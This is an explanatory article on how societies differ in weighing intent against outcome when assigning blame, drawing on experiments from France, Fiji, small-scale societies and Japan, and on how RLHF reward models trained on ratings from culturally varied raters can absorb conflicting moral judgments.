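# Cultural differences in weighing intent against outcome, and reward models trained on raters from many countries

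## Intent, outcome and blame, and how ratings train a language model

When one person harms another, most adults consider both what the person meant to do and what happened as a result, though societies differ in how much weight they give each. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them partly on people's ratings of answers. Some of those answers deal with fault, such as whether to forgive a friend or who should pay for a broken phone. If the raters come from several countries that assign blame differently, their ratings can train a single model toward conflicting judgments.

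### Four cases

Psychologists who study blame mostly use a two-by-two grid of whether the agent meant harm and whether harm followed. In *The Effects of Intent, Outcome, and Causality on Moral Judgments*, Gaboriaud, Gautheron and colleagues (2022) wrote each of their stories in all four combinations. In one story, Valerie has to drive home and asks Cindy to order her a non-alcoholic cocktail, and Cindy orders a homemade one.

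| | No harm follows | Harm follows |
|---|---|---|
| Cindy thinks the cocktail has no alcohol in it | No violation: Valerie gets home safely | Accident: Valerie is unfit to drive and crashes |
| Cindy thinks the cocktail has alcohol in it | Failed attempt: Valerie is fit to drive and gets home safely | Intentional harm: Valerie is unfit to drive and crashes |

An accident here is harm that someone causes without intending to, and a failed attempt is an act meant to harm that causes none. The grid also gives two measures. Intent weight is how much a judgment of an act changes when the agent meant the harm rather than not, and outcome weight is how much it changes when harm results rather than not.

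Nearly all the information about how a judge weighs intent against outcome comes from accidents and failed attempts. Suppose one judge adds three points of condemnation for bad intent and one for harm, while a second adds one for bad intent and three for harm. Both give Cindy zero when she neither intends nor causes harm and four when she deliberately causes the crash, so those two cases don't distinguish the judges. If she causes the crash by accident, the first judge gives her one point and the second gives her three. If she tries to cause it and fails, the first gives her three and the second gives her one.

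The weights of real judges can be estimated in the same way, though their ratings fit less neatly. In *Wrongness and Blame Judgments and Their Dynamics*, Gaboriaud, Gautheron and colleagues (2024) analysed ratings from 144 French psychology students, nearly all women, who each judged sixty such stories on a scale from 0 to 6. Bad intent raised the average rating by 2.46 points. The average was 3.72 when the agent caused harm and 2.49 when no harm occurred, so the outcome weight was about 1.2, half the intent weight. The two effects did not simply add up, because the presence of harm, whoever caused it, added 0.85 points when the agent had meant no harm and 0.71 when she had.

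### Wrong, to blame, punishable, liable

"Condemnation" covers several judgments, and people can make one without the others. They can judge an act wrong, blame the person who did it, think others should punish that person, or think someone has a duty to make good the loss. A guest who faints and knocks over a lamp has done nothing wrong, and few hosts would blame or punish her, but she may still feel that she should replace it.

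The law also separates intent from outcome. For most serious crimes, a prosecutor must prove mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind", which is the defendant's mental state. Young and Saxe (2011) give the case of a hunter who fires at a bird and hits his hunting partner. People generally forgive him, and the legal penalty is small. If he had aimed at his partner, the same shot would be a grave crime. Intent also distinguishes murder from manslaughter. Strict liability, by contrast, holds someone responsible for a harm whatever they intended or knew. In many countries, the maker of a defective product owes compensation to the people it injures, however carefully the product was made. In *Mental states*, a review of the field, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) place moral judgments, norms and laws on a continuum "from fully mind-contingent to effectively mind-blind".

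The best-known evidence that ordinary people keep some of these judgments separate comes from *Crime and punishment*, by the psychologist Fiery Cushman (2008). The paper opens with two men who drive home drunk and skid on the same icy roads. Hal hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine in Massachusetts, while Peter hits a girl and faces two and a half to fifteen years in prison. The two men seem to have behaved equally badly, yet giving them equal sentences seems absurd. Philosophers call this puzzle moral luck. Cushman suggested that people use different information to judge how wrong an act was and how much punishment it deserves.

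To test it he recruited visitors to a website and gave each of them eight short stories. In one, Jenny is welding in a sculpture class while her partner holds the metal. Jenny either wants to burn her partner's hand or does not; she either believes that the heat will reach it or does not; and the hand either burns or escapes because the partner happens to let go. Cushman split intent into belief and desire because an intentional harm normally involves both. Each participant answered only one kind of question, with 160 people per question. He then worked out how much of the variation between versions of the same story each factor explained:

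| Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was the behaviour? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does the agent deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Jenny's state of mind matters most in every row. Outcomes, in the last column, explain almost none of the variation in wrongness but about a fifth of the variation in blame and punishment.

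Cushman explains this with two competing mental processes. In the first, people start from a harm and look for whoever caused it, and in the second, they start from an act and consider the actor's mental state. Judgments of wrongness depend on the second process, while judgments of blame and punishment depend on both. Suppose Jenny tries to burn her partner, who lets go of the hot metal in time but then picks up another piece and gets burned. Cushman made the odd prediction that people would blame Jenny less than if nobody had been hurt, because there is now a harm and she did not cause it. Participants did blame her markedly less, while their wrongness ratings fell only slightly. A single process that added up intent and harm seems unlikely to produce this result.

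The gap between blame and wrongness may be smaller than the table suggests. Cushman used eight story settings and asked different people about blame and wrongness. When Gaboriaud and colleagues asked the same students both questions in 2024, the presence of harm added 0.83 points to blame and 0.73 to wrongness, a difference that could be due to chance. Whether the agent had caused the harm mattered slightly more for blame than for wrongness. The researchers acknowledge that asking one person both questions may blur them, so the result does not overturn Cushman's. It does suggest that a large effect of outcome is more safely expected in judgments of punishment than in judgments of blame.

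### Bad luck or carelessness

A more basic objection is that participants in these studies may not be reacting to the outcome at all. Cushman never told his readers whether Jenny took precautions. A reader who learns that the hand burned might reasonably conclude that she should have asked the teacher, or told her partner to wear gloves. The reader would then be blaming her for negligence, and using the outcome only as evidence of it. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023), in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, set out to separate the effects of outcome and negligence.

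Three hundred people, 83% of them British, read a story about a man named Garmess who comes home early, hears noises upstairs and kills a stranger in his daughter's bedroom. Depending on the version, the stranger is a burglar or the daughter's boyfriend, whom Garmess had never met and who had keys to the house. Garmess uses either a gun or a baseball bat. Participants rated Garmess's blame, wrongness, deserved punishment and negligence from 0 to 10.

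People punished Garmess 2.00 points more when he killed the boyfriend rather than a burglar. Perceived negligence accounted for 1.66 of those points, because people thought he was more careless when the victim was innocent and punished him more for it. The direct effect of the outcome, 0.31 points, was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Perceived negligence also accounted for 1.55 of the 1.76-point increase in wrongness ratings. For blame, the effect through negligence was larger than the total effect of 1.12 points.

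Both versions, however, end in a death, and many people think a burglar's death is a bad outcome too. So the researchers ran a second experiment, with 241 people (56% British and 32% American), in which the burglar ran away unhurt. They also added a version in which Garmess is unarmed and only calls out, startling the visitor, who then falls down the stairs. The results supported their theory less well. Each extra point of perceived severity raised punishment by 0.44 points, and 0.24 of that did not depend on judgments of negligence, causal responsibility or intention. For blame, the total effect was 0.35 points, and the direct part, 0.07, could be due to chance. People seemed to punish only when the agent was careless and someone got hurt.

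A sceptic could also argue, following the psychologist Mark Alicke, that a bad outcome makes people want to condemn the agent, and that they call the agent negligent afterwards to justify it. The statistics that split an effect into direct and indirect parts cannot show whether the condemnation or the judgment of negligence came first. The case of the unarmed Garmess is better evidence. If outcomes alone drove condemnation, people should have judged him more harshly when the visitor died, but they made no detectable distinction on any of the three judgments. People may still rationalise when the agent was a little careless, but carelessness itself plainly matters. This complicates any comparison between societies, because a community that seems to weigh outcomes heavily may simply expect people to take more care.

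### A wrecked motorbike

Take an invented case. A user tells a chatbot that his cousin borrowed his motorbike, rode it carefully and wrecked it, and asks what the cousin owes him. The model produces three possible answers:

- Answer A excuses the cousin. He meant no harm and took care, so he owes nothing.
- Answer B holds him fully liable. He took the bike and brought back a wreck, and his good intentions change nothing.
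- Answer C treats him as not to blame, but says that he owes the repair.

This case is an accident as the grid defines it. A fits a judge who gives outcomes almost no weight in such cases, and B is strict liability. C separates blame from repair, which Cushman's four questions did not cover. The word "carefully" is meant to rule out negligence, but some readers will suspect that the rider was careless because the motorbike was wrecked.

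Suppose a rater compares A with B and picks B. She may think that the cousin did wrong, that he deserves blame, or only that he should pay, but her choice doesn't show which. Cushman found that the weight people give to intent and outcome depends on the question they are answering, and raters asked "which answer is better?" each have to choose which of these questions to answer.

### From comparisons to scores

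The standard method for using such clicks is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect people's preferences and fit a reward model to them, then train the language model to get higher scores from the reward model. Without the first step, the model only continues text. Lambert shows one that completes a sentence about the American president in 2006 with the right name, then continues with unrelated fragments of web pages.

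Raters compare answers because comparing is easier than writing. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that it is hard to write one correct response that captures qualities such as tone or politeness, but most people can choose between two responses. Their running example comes from PRISM, a public collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model named Jacob Zuma, and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second. That question had a factual answer, whereas the motorbike case depends only on the rater's view of what cousins owe each other. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), preference data are judgments that people make under instructions, time pressure and cultural context, and two reasonable raters may disagree.

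A reward model turns the comparisons into scores. It reads a question and an answer and returns a single number, r. The usual link between these numbers and people's choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians have used since 1952:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B. It is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A's score is one point higher, 88% if it is two points higher, and 98% if it is four points higher.

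The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change its predictions. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning on its own, and it doesn't measure how right an answer is. The formula also places all the answers to a question on a single scale. If C scores one point higher than A, and A scores one point higher than B, then C must score two points higher than B. The model then predicts that raters will choose C over B 88% of the time, whether or not they actually do.

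Training begins with more or less arbitrary scores. For each comparison, the computer calculates the probability of the rater's choice under the current scores, then adjusts the model to raise that probability. Suppose B and C start with equal scores and a rater picks C. That choice had a probability of 50%, and the adjustment raises C's score and lowers B's. If C already leads by two points and another rater picks B, that choice had a probability of only 12%, so the adjustment towards B is larger. Over many comparisons, the scores settle where the upward and downward adjustments balance.

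According to Liu and colleagues, engineers usually build a reward model by taking a trained language model and replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. The rest of the network already turns text into a long list of numerical features (8,192 of them in one common model), and training finds how much each should count. Because the model scores every answer from these same features instead of storing a separate score for each, a preference about motorbikes can affect the score of an answer about a borrowed ladder. For the same reason, training may have effects nobody intended, such as higher scores for longer answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) covers both Bradley–Terry reward models and a newer kind that first writes a critique of the answer and then derives a score from it.

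The comparisons can come from people who disagree with one another. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a score fitted to many people's comparisons depends on whom the developers sampled and which formula they used, so it is not a neutral measure of "human preference".

### From scores to answers

In the last step, the language model writes answers to a large set of questions, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward model only approximates what raters like, so without a limit on these changes, the language model can drift towards odd text that scores well because of the reward model's errors. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point. Liu and colleagues write the goal as the average score minus τ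 times the distance between the new model and the old one, where the developers choose τ.

The size of τ strongly affects how often the trained model gives second-place answers. Suppose the original model gives A, B and C with equal probability, and the reward model scores C at 2, A at 1 and B at 0. The mathematically best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/τ) and rescales the results to sum to one. With τ at 1, the trained model gives C 67% of the time, A 24% and B 9%. With the same ratings and τ at 0.5, C rises to 87%, A falls to 12% and B falls below 2%.

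Human ratings are no longer the only influence at this stage. Lambert treats RLHF as one part of a wider process called post-training, which also includes instruction tuning, where the model imitates good examples, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that it trains the model towards values set out in a written constitution, and that paid workers still help to improve its models through "preference selection", among other tasks. The motorbike case has no checkable answer, since no calculation shows what the cousin owes. Guidance there has to come from the raters, a written set of values, or whatever the model absorbed from its original training text.

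## Field experiments on intent in small-scale societies

The French students and the British and American adults in these experiments belong to the populations that psychologists study most, which researchers call WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). A small-scale society is a community of foragers, herders or small farmers, organised largely through kinship and local ties. Anthropologists had long suspected that people in some of these communities care less about what an offender intended. The anthropologist Clark Barrett and fourteen colleagues set out to test this idea, and knew of no earlier experiment that had done so in a small-scale society.

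### Ten societies and four stories

Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, presented the same stories to 322 people in ten societies on six continents. Eight were small-scale: the Hadza of Tanzania, the Himba of Namibia, the Tsimane of Bolivia, the Shuar of Ecuador, the Martu of Australia, the Karo Batak of Indonesia, the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea, and villagers on Yasawa Island in Fiji. The other two were Western: urban Los Angeles and rural Storozhnitsa, a mountain village in Ukraine. An experienced ethnographer ran the study at each site, and the team translated the stories into the local language and back to catch errors.

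In the four stories, a man hits someone, takes someone's bag, poisons the village well, or eats a food his community disapproves of. The food was dog in Los Angeles and snake among the Hadza. Each story came in four versions. In the first version of the theft story, Alex takes Bob's bag deliberately. In the second, he mistakes it for his own. The other two versions leave out his intention and give a motive instead. In one he has seen expensive jewellery in the bag, and in the other only some cheap lettuce.

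The researchers grouped the deliberate and jewellery versions as "high intent" and the other two as "low intent" because a stated motive shifted people's ratings about as much as a stated intention did. Some of their intent effect therefore comes from motive, which makes it a little broader than intent weight as defined earlier.

Each participant heard four stories and answered six questions about each on five-point scales. Three questions asked for moral judgments: how bad the act was, whether the man deserved punishment or reward, and whether other people would now think him a good or bad person. The other three checked how the participant had understood the story, for instance whether the man had acted on purpose. The three moral ratings were correlated, so the researchers analysed them jointly. Cushman had found that judgments of punishment depend on outcomes much more than judgments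 of wrongness do, but this study could hardly have detected that difference, because the bad act takes place in every version. The stories therefore include accidents but no failed attempts, so the study measures only the weight people give to intent.

### How much intent mattered

Across the ten societies combined, the odds of a harsher rating were five times as high for deliberate wrongs as for accidental ones. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If half of a group would call an accidental wrong at least "bad", the odds are 1 to 1. Multiplying those odds by five gives 5 to 1, which means about 83% of the group would call the deliberate wrong at least "bad". The researchers also described deliberate wrongs as "five times more likely" to draw a harsher rating, which overstates the result, since 83% is less than twice 50%.

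The statistical model works with the logarithm of the odds and uses the same S-shaped curve as the Bradley–Terry formula. The average effect of intent is 1.62, which is an odds ratio of 5.05, and the standard deviation across societies is 0.51. A society one standard deviation below the average has an effect of 1.11, an odds ratio of about 3, and a society one standard deviation above has an effect of 2.13, an odds ratio of about 8.4. If half of a group rated an accident harshly, intent would raise that share to 75% in the first society and 89% in the second. About two thirds of societies should fall between these two if the effects follow a bell curve, as the model assumes.

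Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa showed the largest effects. At the other end, the Yasawans and the Himba showed no significant overall effect of intent.

It is easy to read too much into that last result. Each society had about 32 participants, who each heard four of the sixteen versions, so only about eight people in a typical society heard any given version. A society two standard deviations below the average would still have an odds ratio of 1.8, which a sample of that size could easily miss. In *Cultural variation in the mitigation of moral judgments*, a Cognition and Culture blog post, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier noted from the study's supplementary material that Yasawans did tend to rate deliberate wrongs as worse and more deserving of punishment. Oddly, they also tended to think that a man's reputation would suffer more from the less intentional ones. Averaging the three ratings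 partly cancels these tendencies. Mercier wondered whether Yasawans prize competence above benevolence, and added that ignoring intent can make sense where trust is low, because anyone can make a wrong look like an accident.

The effect of intent varied as much with the kind of wrong as with the society (the standard deviation was 0.50 across stories and 0.51 across societies). High intent multiplied the odds of a harsher rating by about 20 for theft and by 7 for poisoning, even though people thought poisoning was the worst of the four acts. For eating forbidden food, the factor was only 1.5, just short of statistical significance. People had different reasons for ignoring intent in the food story. Barrett later noted that people in Los Angeles judged eating dog to be neutral whether or not the man knew what he was eating, while the Hadza thought eating snake was bad either way.

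Barrett and colleagues found that the effect of intent hardly varied between societies for food taboos, varied moderately for hitting and poisoning, and varied most for theft. One might have expected the most variation for food taboos, since earlier Western studies had found that intent counts least there. *Moral status of accidents*, a commentary by the neuroscientist Rebecca Saxe in the same journal issue, describes how people judged Alex for taking the bag. People in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa largely excused him if he picked it up by mistake. Himba adults thought the mistake almost as bad as a motivated theft, and Sursurunga adults wanted the same punishment in both cases. The borrowed motorbike from the previous section is also a case of lost property, so it most resembles the story on which these societies differed most.

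### Excuses for a punch

A second set of stories held the act constant and varied the excuse. One man always hits another. In the plain version he simply does it on purpose, and in the others he has one of five possible excuses:

- Self-defence: the other man is attacking him.
- Necessity: he has to get to a bucket to put out a fire.
- Mistake of fact: he thinks he is breaking up a fight, but the two people were only playing.
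- Insanity: he has a history of mental illness.
- Different moral beliefs: he believes that hitting a weak person to toughen him up is praiseworthy, though his community does not.

People in all ten societies accepted self-defence and necessity, and condemnation often fell to about zero. The odds of a harsher rating were 25 times higher in the other versions of the story than in these two. People in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa even thought self-defence praiseworthy. Societies differed on mistake and insanity, which excused a great deal in the two Western samples and nothing in some others, including the Yasawans. No society excused the man for sincerely believing that hitting people was good for them.

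Barrett and colleagues distinguished two versions of the moral intent hypothesis. The strong version is that people everywhere take an agent's reasons into account in most moral judgments, above all when someone gets hurt. The weak version is that reasons play some part in every society, though the part may differ by place and situation. They concluded that their results fit the weak version and count against the strong one.

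Even the weak version needs some care, because a knife attack or a fire is visible, so a judge who ignored mental states could still accept self-defence and necessity. Saxe thought that comparing two of the stories tested more directly whether people consider mental states. Clark punches David because he wrongly believes that David is attacking his son. Ethan punches Fred, who is blocking the way to a dangerous fire, and then finds that someone else has already put it out. Neither punch was needed, yet people in every society except Los Angeles, including the Yasawans, judged Clark much more harshly. Saxe inferred that Yasawans do consider what a person believed and what he ought to have known. The argument is suggestive, but someone who went by the visible facts alone could also distinguish the two cases, because there really was a fire and there was never an attack.

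Saxe also pointed out that the Yasawans had no trouble telling deliberate acts from accidents when interviewers asked them directly. Many Yasawans follow a norm that anthropologists call opacity of mind, which holds that people cannot or should not guess at other people's thoughts. They may consider it rude to talk about another person's intentions, in which case their public answers could differ from their private opinions.

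### Doubts about the ratings

The sharpest criticism came from the anthropologist Dan Sperber in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, a May 2016 post on the Cognition and Culture blog. He doubted that words such as "bad", "on purpose" and "punishment" mean nearly the same thing in ten languages, and if they don't, it makes little sense to compare the answers as numbers. He especially doubted Saxe's interpretation that the Yasawans judged every wrong to be punishable whatever the intention. In his view, they had given every act the same mild rating, near the midpoint of the scale. He suggested that they may have thought pointing to the middle was the proper way to answer a visitor's questions.

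He also complained that the researchers had left out what anthropologists already knew about these communities. The theft story takes place among strangers, but on Yasawa nearly everyone knows everyone else. Earlier fieldwork there found that villagers think it more acceptable to steal from an expensive tourist resort than from a neighbour. A Yasawan who rates the theft mildly may therefore be reacting to the victim being a stranger.

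*Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, a study of five small-scale and two large-scale societies, independently supports this worry. It reports substantial evidence that adults condemn a wrong less when it happened far away or long ago, or when a local authority has accepted it. A story about strangers in a market may seem local in one society and remote in another. If it seems remote, people rate even a deliberate theft mildly, which leaves little room for intent to make a difference.

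Barrett conceded in a reply on Cognition and Culture that it was quite possible that "some, much, or all" of the differences came from how people had interpreted the stories. But he saw a trade-off between collecting comparable data in many places and understanding any one place in depth, and his team had chosen the first. He was also glad to have offered no explanation for the pattern, because he thought it would probably have been wrong and people would have associated it with the paper anyway. Another commenter, Thom Scott-Phillips, asked how the headline that moral judgments themselves vary could be justified if people may have understood the stories differently. Barrett answered that people who called an act very bad also thought the man's reputation would suffer and wanted him punished, as one would expect if they were making moral judgments of some kind.

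That answer addresses whether the ratings were moral, but not whether people in different places were judging the same event. For the poisoned well, for example, Barrett and Saxe (2021) later suggested in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* that people who depend on scarce water may think it inherently dangerous to put anything into a shared well. If so, they would condemn the man for carelessness even though he believed his insecticide was safe. Nobes and colleagues had found the same ambiguity among British adults judging Garmess.

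Sperber's suspicion that the Yasawans were just pointing to the midpoint is easier to answer. They accepted self-defence and necessity as excuses for a punch, so they can't have pointed to the middle every time.

Sperber wanted researchers to study each community's own ideas before designing experiments, and he held up the work of Rita Astuti and Maurice Bloch as a model. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, looked at how people in Madagascar reason about incest. Villagers there believe that incest brings catastrophe even if the couple didn't know they were related, that innocent people suffer, and that the whole community has to repair the damage. Yet the same villagers understand the role of intention when they discuss other wrongs. In Barrett and Saxe's account, someone who accidentally breaks a neighbour's bucket apologises and makes up for the loss, while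 someone who does it deliberately faces a village assembly and punitive damages. The treatment of the accident is close to answer C in the motorbike case, where the cousin isn't blamed but owes the repair. A psychologist who asked only about incest would have wrongly concluded that the Malagasy ignore intent.

Later researchers have tried to explain the differences reported in 2016 by the strength of kinship ties in each society, while Barrett and Saxe themselves came to think that situations matter more than whole cultures.

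### Accidents against failed attempts in Fiji

To see how people weigh intent against outcome, researchers need stories about failed attempts as well as accidents. *Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies* (McNamara, Willard and colleagues, 2019) presented stories with all four combinations of intent and outcome to three groups. The first was 151 people from Yasawa. The second was 219 Indo-Fijians, descendants of labourers whom the British brought from India to Fiji. They live under the same national institutions as the Yasawans and also depend heavily on their families, but they have no norm of opacity. The third was 561 North Americans, of whom 203 were Canadian students and the rest were American adults recruited online.

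The stories covered hitting, theft, poisoning and forbidden food, as before, and added social taboos and failures to cooperate. The team adapted the details to each audience, so the forbidden food was shark for the Yasawans, meat eaten by a vegetarian for the Indo-Fijians, and pork eaten by a man who keeps kosher for the North Americans. Each person judged four stories, rating on scales from −2 to +2 how good or bad the act was and whether the agent deserved reward or punishment.

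Here is how each group answered the good-or-bad question, with its own rating of accidents as the starting point:

| Compared with an accident | Yasawans | Indo-Fijians | North Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violation | 0.81 better | 1.13 better | 0.78 better |
| Failed attempt | 0.20 better | 0.85 worse | 0.50 worse |
| Intentional harm | 0.29 worse | 1.36 worse | 0.66 worse |

The main finding is in the middle row, where Indo-Fijians and North Americans judged failed attempts to do harm worse than accidental harm, while Yasawans judged accidental harm worse. Yasawans also considered intent, because they judged intentional harm worse than either. Answers to the punishment question followed the same pattern, with Yasawans rating failed attempts 0.15 points less punishable than accidents and intentional harm 0.39 points more punishable.

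The table also allows a rough estimate of how much each group weighed intent and outcome. Among Yasawans, bad intent lowered the rating by 0.29 points when harm followed (intentional harm compared with accident) and by 0.61 when it didn't (failed attempt compared with no violation), an average of 0.45. Harm lowered the rating by 0.81 points when the agent meant well and by 0.49 when he meant badly, an average of 0.65. Yasawans therefore gave intent about 70% as much weight as outcome. The same calculation gives 1.67 for intent and 0.82 for outcome among Indo-Fijians, and 0.97 and 0.47 among North Americans. Both groups gave intent about twice as much weight as outcome, as did the French students whom Gaboriaud and colleagues studied.

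The Yasawans differ from the other two groups mainly in giving less weight to intent. The weight they give to outcomes falls between those of the other two groups, although people often describe them as focused on outcomes.

Comparisons of this kind can be distorted by response style, the habit of using a rating scale in a particular way whatever the question. For example, one group may avoid the ends of the scale while another favours the negative half. McNamara and colleagues warn that their data cannot separate such habits from real differences of opinion, so neither the absolute size of the weights nor their finding that Yasawans rated accidents more harshly than the other groups did is very secure. The order in which one group ranks its own cases is much safer. If Yasawans marked everything lower or stayed near the middle of the scale, their four ratings would shift or move closer together,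 but an accident and a failed attempt would not change places. The ratio between the two weights would also stay the same. Response style is also largely avoided when a rater chooses between two chatbot answers, because she only has to say which is better.

The evidence for the Yasawans' preference for failed attempts over accidents is weak for other reasons. The 0.20-point difference has a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.38. The difference in punishment just misses the usual threshold for significance, and the researchers urge caution about it in a footnote.

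A reanalysis of the same data further weakened the finding that Yasawans judge accidents more harshly than failed attempts. In *God's mind on morality*, McNamara, Senanayake and colleagues (2021) separated participants who had also been asked what God would think of each act from those who had not. The 90 Yasawans who answered the questions about God rated accidents 0.40 points worse than failed attempts, but among the others the difference was zero. North Americans judged failed attempts more harshly than accidents in both groups. It is therefore doubtful that Yasawans ordinarily judge accidents more harshly, but it still holds that, unlike North Americans, they don't judge failed attempts more harshly than accidents.

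The three groups may also have interpreted the accidents differently. When interviewers asked whether the agent had acted on purpose or by accident, Yasawans placed the accidents near the midpoint of a five-point scale, while Indo-Fijians and North Americans rated them as more accidental by over a point. The team suggests that Yasawans may be generally reluctant to believe that people do things purely by accident, which would fit local beliefs that sorcery lies behind illness and death. Whatever the reason, a villager who suspects that an "accident" was partly deliberate has grounds to condemn it regardless of the outcome.

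The researchers had tried to prevent this by stating in every story what the agent knew, believed or wanted. Answers to the check questions suggest that this partly worked, since Yasawans rated failed attempts as 0.56 points more deliberate than accidents. That difference also limits how much the objection can explain. If Yasawans weighed intent as heavily as the other groups and only doubted that the accidents were accidental, they should still have judged the failed attempts to be worse, but they didn't.

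The Indo-Fijian results also have a flaw. On average, these participants thought the accidents left the victims slightly better off, by 0.31 points on the positive side of the scale. They may have judged accidents leniently partly because they saw little harm in them. If so, the 0.85-point gap between accidents and failed attempts, the widest of the three groups, overstates how much they care about intent.

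### Chiefs, chief executives and side effects

People have to decide whether an act was intentional before they can weigh the intention, and societies differ in this judgment too. The evidence comes from a scenario that the philosopher Joshua Knobe published in 2003. The chairman of a company approves a plan to raise profits, knowing that it will also harm the environment and saying that he doesn't care. Among Knobe's participants, 82% said that he harmed the environment intentionally. In a second version, the plan helps the environment and the chairman again doesn't care, but only 23% said that he helped it intentionally. People seem readier to see intention behind a bad side effect than behind a good one.

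Robbins, Shepard and Rochat (2017), in *Variations in judgments of intentional action and moral evaluation across eight cultures*, tested 464 people in the United States, Samoa, Vanuatu, Costa Rica, South Korea, Honduras and two communities on a coffee plantation in Mexico, one of local employees and one of Guatemalan migrants. In their adapted scenario, a leader approves an agricultural policy that raises the community's profits and affects its land and crops. The leader is the High Chief of a village in Samoa, Vanuatu and Costa Rica, and a chief executive elsewhere. Participants said whether he had acted intentionally and rated his blame or praise from 0 to 6.

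Americans, South Koreans and the Mexican plantation workers clearly showed Knobe's pattern. In one American sample, 80% thought the harm was intentional and 30% thought the help was. Results from Costa Rica, Honduras and the Guatemalan migrants were in the same direction but not statistically significant. In Samoa the pattern reversed. More people thought the chief had intentionally helped the land than thought he had intentionally harmed it, and they gave him somewhat more praise than blame. Results from Vanuatu were in the same direction as Samoa's.

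The evidence for a reversal is stronger in Samoa than in Vanuatu. Every participant in both places judged both versions of the story, and about half gave the same answer about intention each time. Of the 37 Samoans who changed their answer, about 27 called only the help intentional. In Vanuatu, 18 of 28 did. Robbins and colleagues report both splits as significant, but 28 flips of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 18 to 10 nearly one time in five. Some other samples were very small, with 16 and 17 people in the two plantation groups and 21 in Costa Rica, of whom only 9 heard the harmful version.

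"High Chief" may mean something different from "chief executive", or the local word for "intentionally" may be a poor match for the English one. To test the first explanation, the researchers gave 56 American students the High Chief story. The students answered just as other Americans had about the executive, with 82% calling the harm intentional and 14% calling the help intentional. This experiment was in English, so it could not test for a translation problem, but the researchers point out that the languages of Samoa and Vanuatu are very different from each other and the answers still went the same way in both places.

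The researchers' better argument against a translation error comes from a further experiment with 61 of the same participants in Samoa and Vanuatu. This time an ordinary villager, a man in some versions and a woman in others, made the decision instead of the chief. About nine in ten people had said that the chief intentionally helped the land, but for the villager the figure fell to 42% in Samoa and 56% in Vanuatu. A badly translated word should have distorted the answers about both the chief and the villager. Participants also blamed the villager more than the chief for the same harm, with ratings of 5.08 and 3.84 out of 6.

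Rank also mattered in the United States, but there people were more likely to see harm as intentional when the decision-maker was powerful. In one sample of students, 92% said that a chief executive harmed the environment intentionally, compared with about half of a similar sample who read about a co-worker. However, the Americans blamed the two about equally, so rank affected judgments of intent without a detectable effect on blame. The Costa Rican results are a problem for any explanation based on chiefs, because the villagers there also have a chief but showed no reversal. The researchers attributed this to the small sample and to the influence of a Westernised central government on how the community manages its land.

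Robbins and colleagues suspect that blame means something different when its target is a chief. In societies like Samoa and Vanuatu, blaming someone implies that he should be punished, and punishing people is usually the chief's job. If they are right, some participants may have been telling the interviewer what it is proper to say about a chief. Saxe raised the same possibility about the Yasawans, who are reluctant to discuss other people's thoughts. People in both studies answered face to face, often to someone from their own area. Someone who rates chatbot answers alone at a screen is under less pressure to say what is proper and might choose differently, but none of these experiments compared public answers with private ones.

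## Differences between industrialised countries

Rating chatbot answers requires literacy and an internet connection, so few raters will come from villages like those on Yasawa. Most will have grown up with schools, police and courts, and people with that background may differ much less from one another. Researchers have compared such groups since the 1970s, usually North Americans with East Asians.

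### Detroit, Yokohama and Kanazawa

In 1977 the American researchers V. Lee Hamilton and Joseph Sanders surveyed 678 people in Detroit. Japanese colleagues then used the same stories to survey 600 people in Yokohama, which they thought comparable to Detroit, and 640 in Kanazawa, a smaller city where they expected more traditional views. All three surveys used random samples of residents, which is rare in research on blame.

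*Punishment and the Individual in the United States and Japan* (Hamilton, Sanders and colleagues, 1988) describes four stories about people who know or deal with each other and three about strangers. Each story had several versions, in which the researchers varied what the wrongdoer meant to do, how bad the consequences were and whether he or she had done such things before. In the first four stories they also varied whether somebody else had influenced the act. Social role differed between stories, and some wrongdoers were the victim's equal while others had authority over the victim.

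*Universals in Judging Wrongdoing* (1983), an early report from the project, found that most of the Detroit results held in both Japanese cities. Americans gave more weight to the deed, while Japanese people gave more to the wrongdoer's role and the social context. "Deed" here covers both the mental state and the consequences, so the finding does not mean that Japanese people care about outcomes instead of intentions. When Detroit and Kanazawa differed over punishment, Detroit residents responded more to both intent and severity, while Kanazawa residents responded more to whether someone else had influenced the act.

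Residents of Kanazawa, the more traditional city, did not give more traditional answers than Yokohama residents either. According to *Two Faces of Justice* (1994), a review of Hamilton and Sanders's 1992 book about the surveys, Yokohama residents generally held wrongdoers more responsible, but neither city's residents clearly made more use of role and context.

The gaps are easiest to see in a simple yes-or-no question, whether anything should happen to the wrongdoer at all (for the robber, whether he should go to prison):

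| Story | Detroit | Kanazawa | Yokohama |
|---|---|---|---|
| A boy hurts his twin in a fight over baseball | 85% | 70% | 63% |
| A mother harms a child who won't sleep | 26% | 56% | 51% |
| A salesman sells a defective car | 84% | 85% | 86% |
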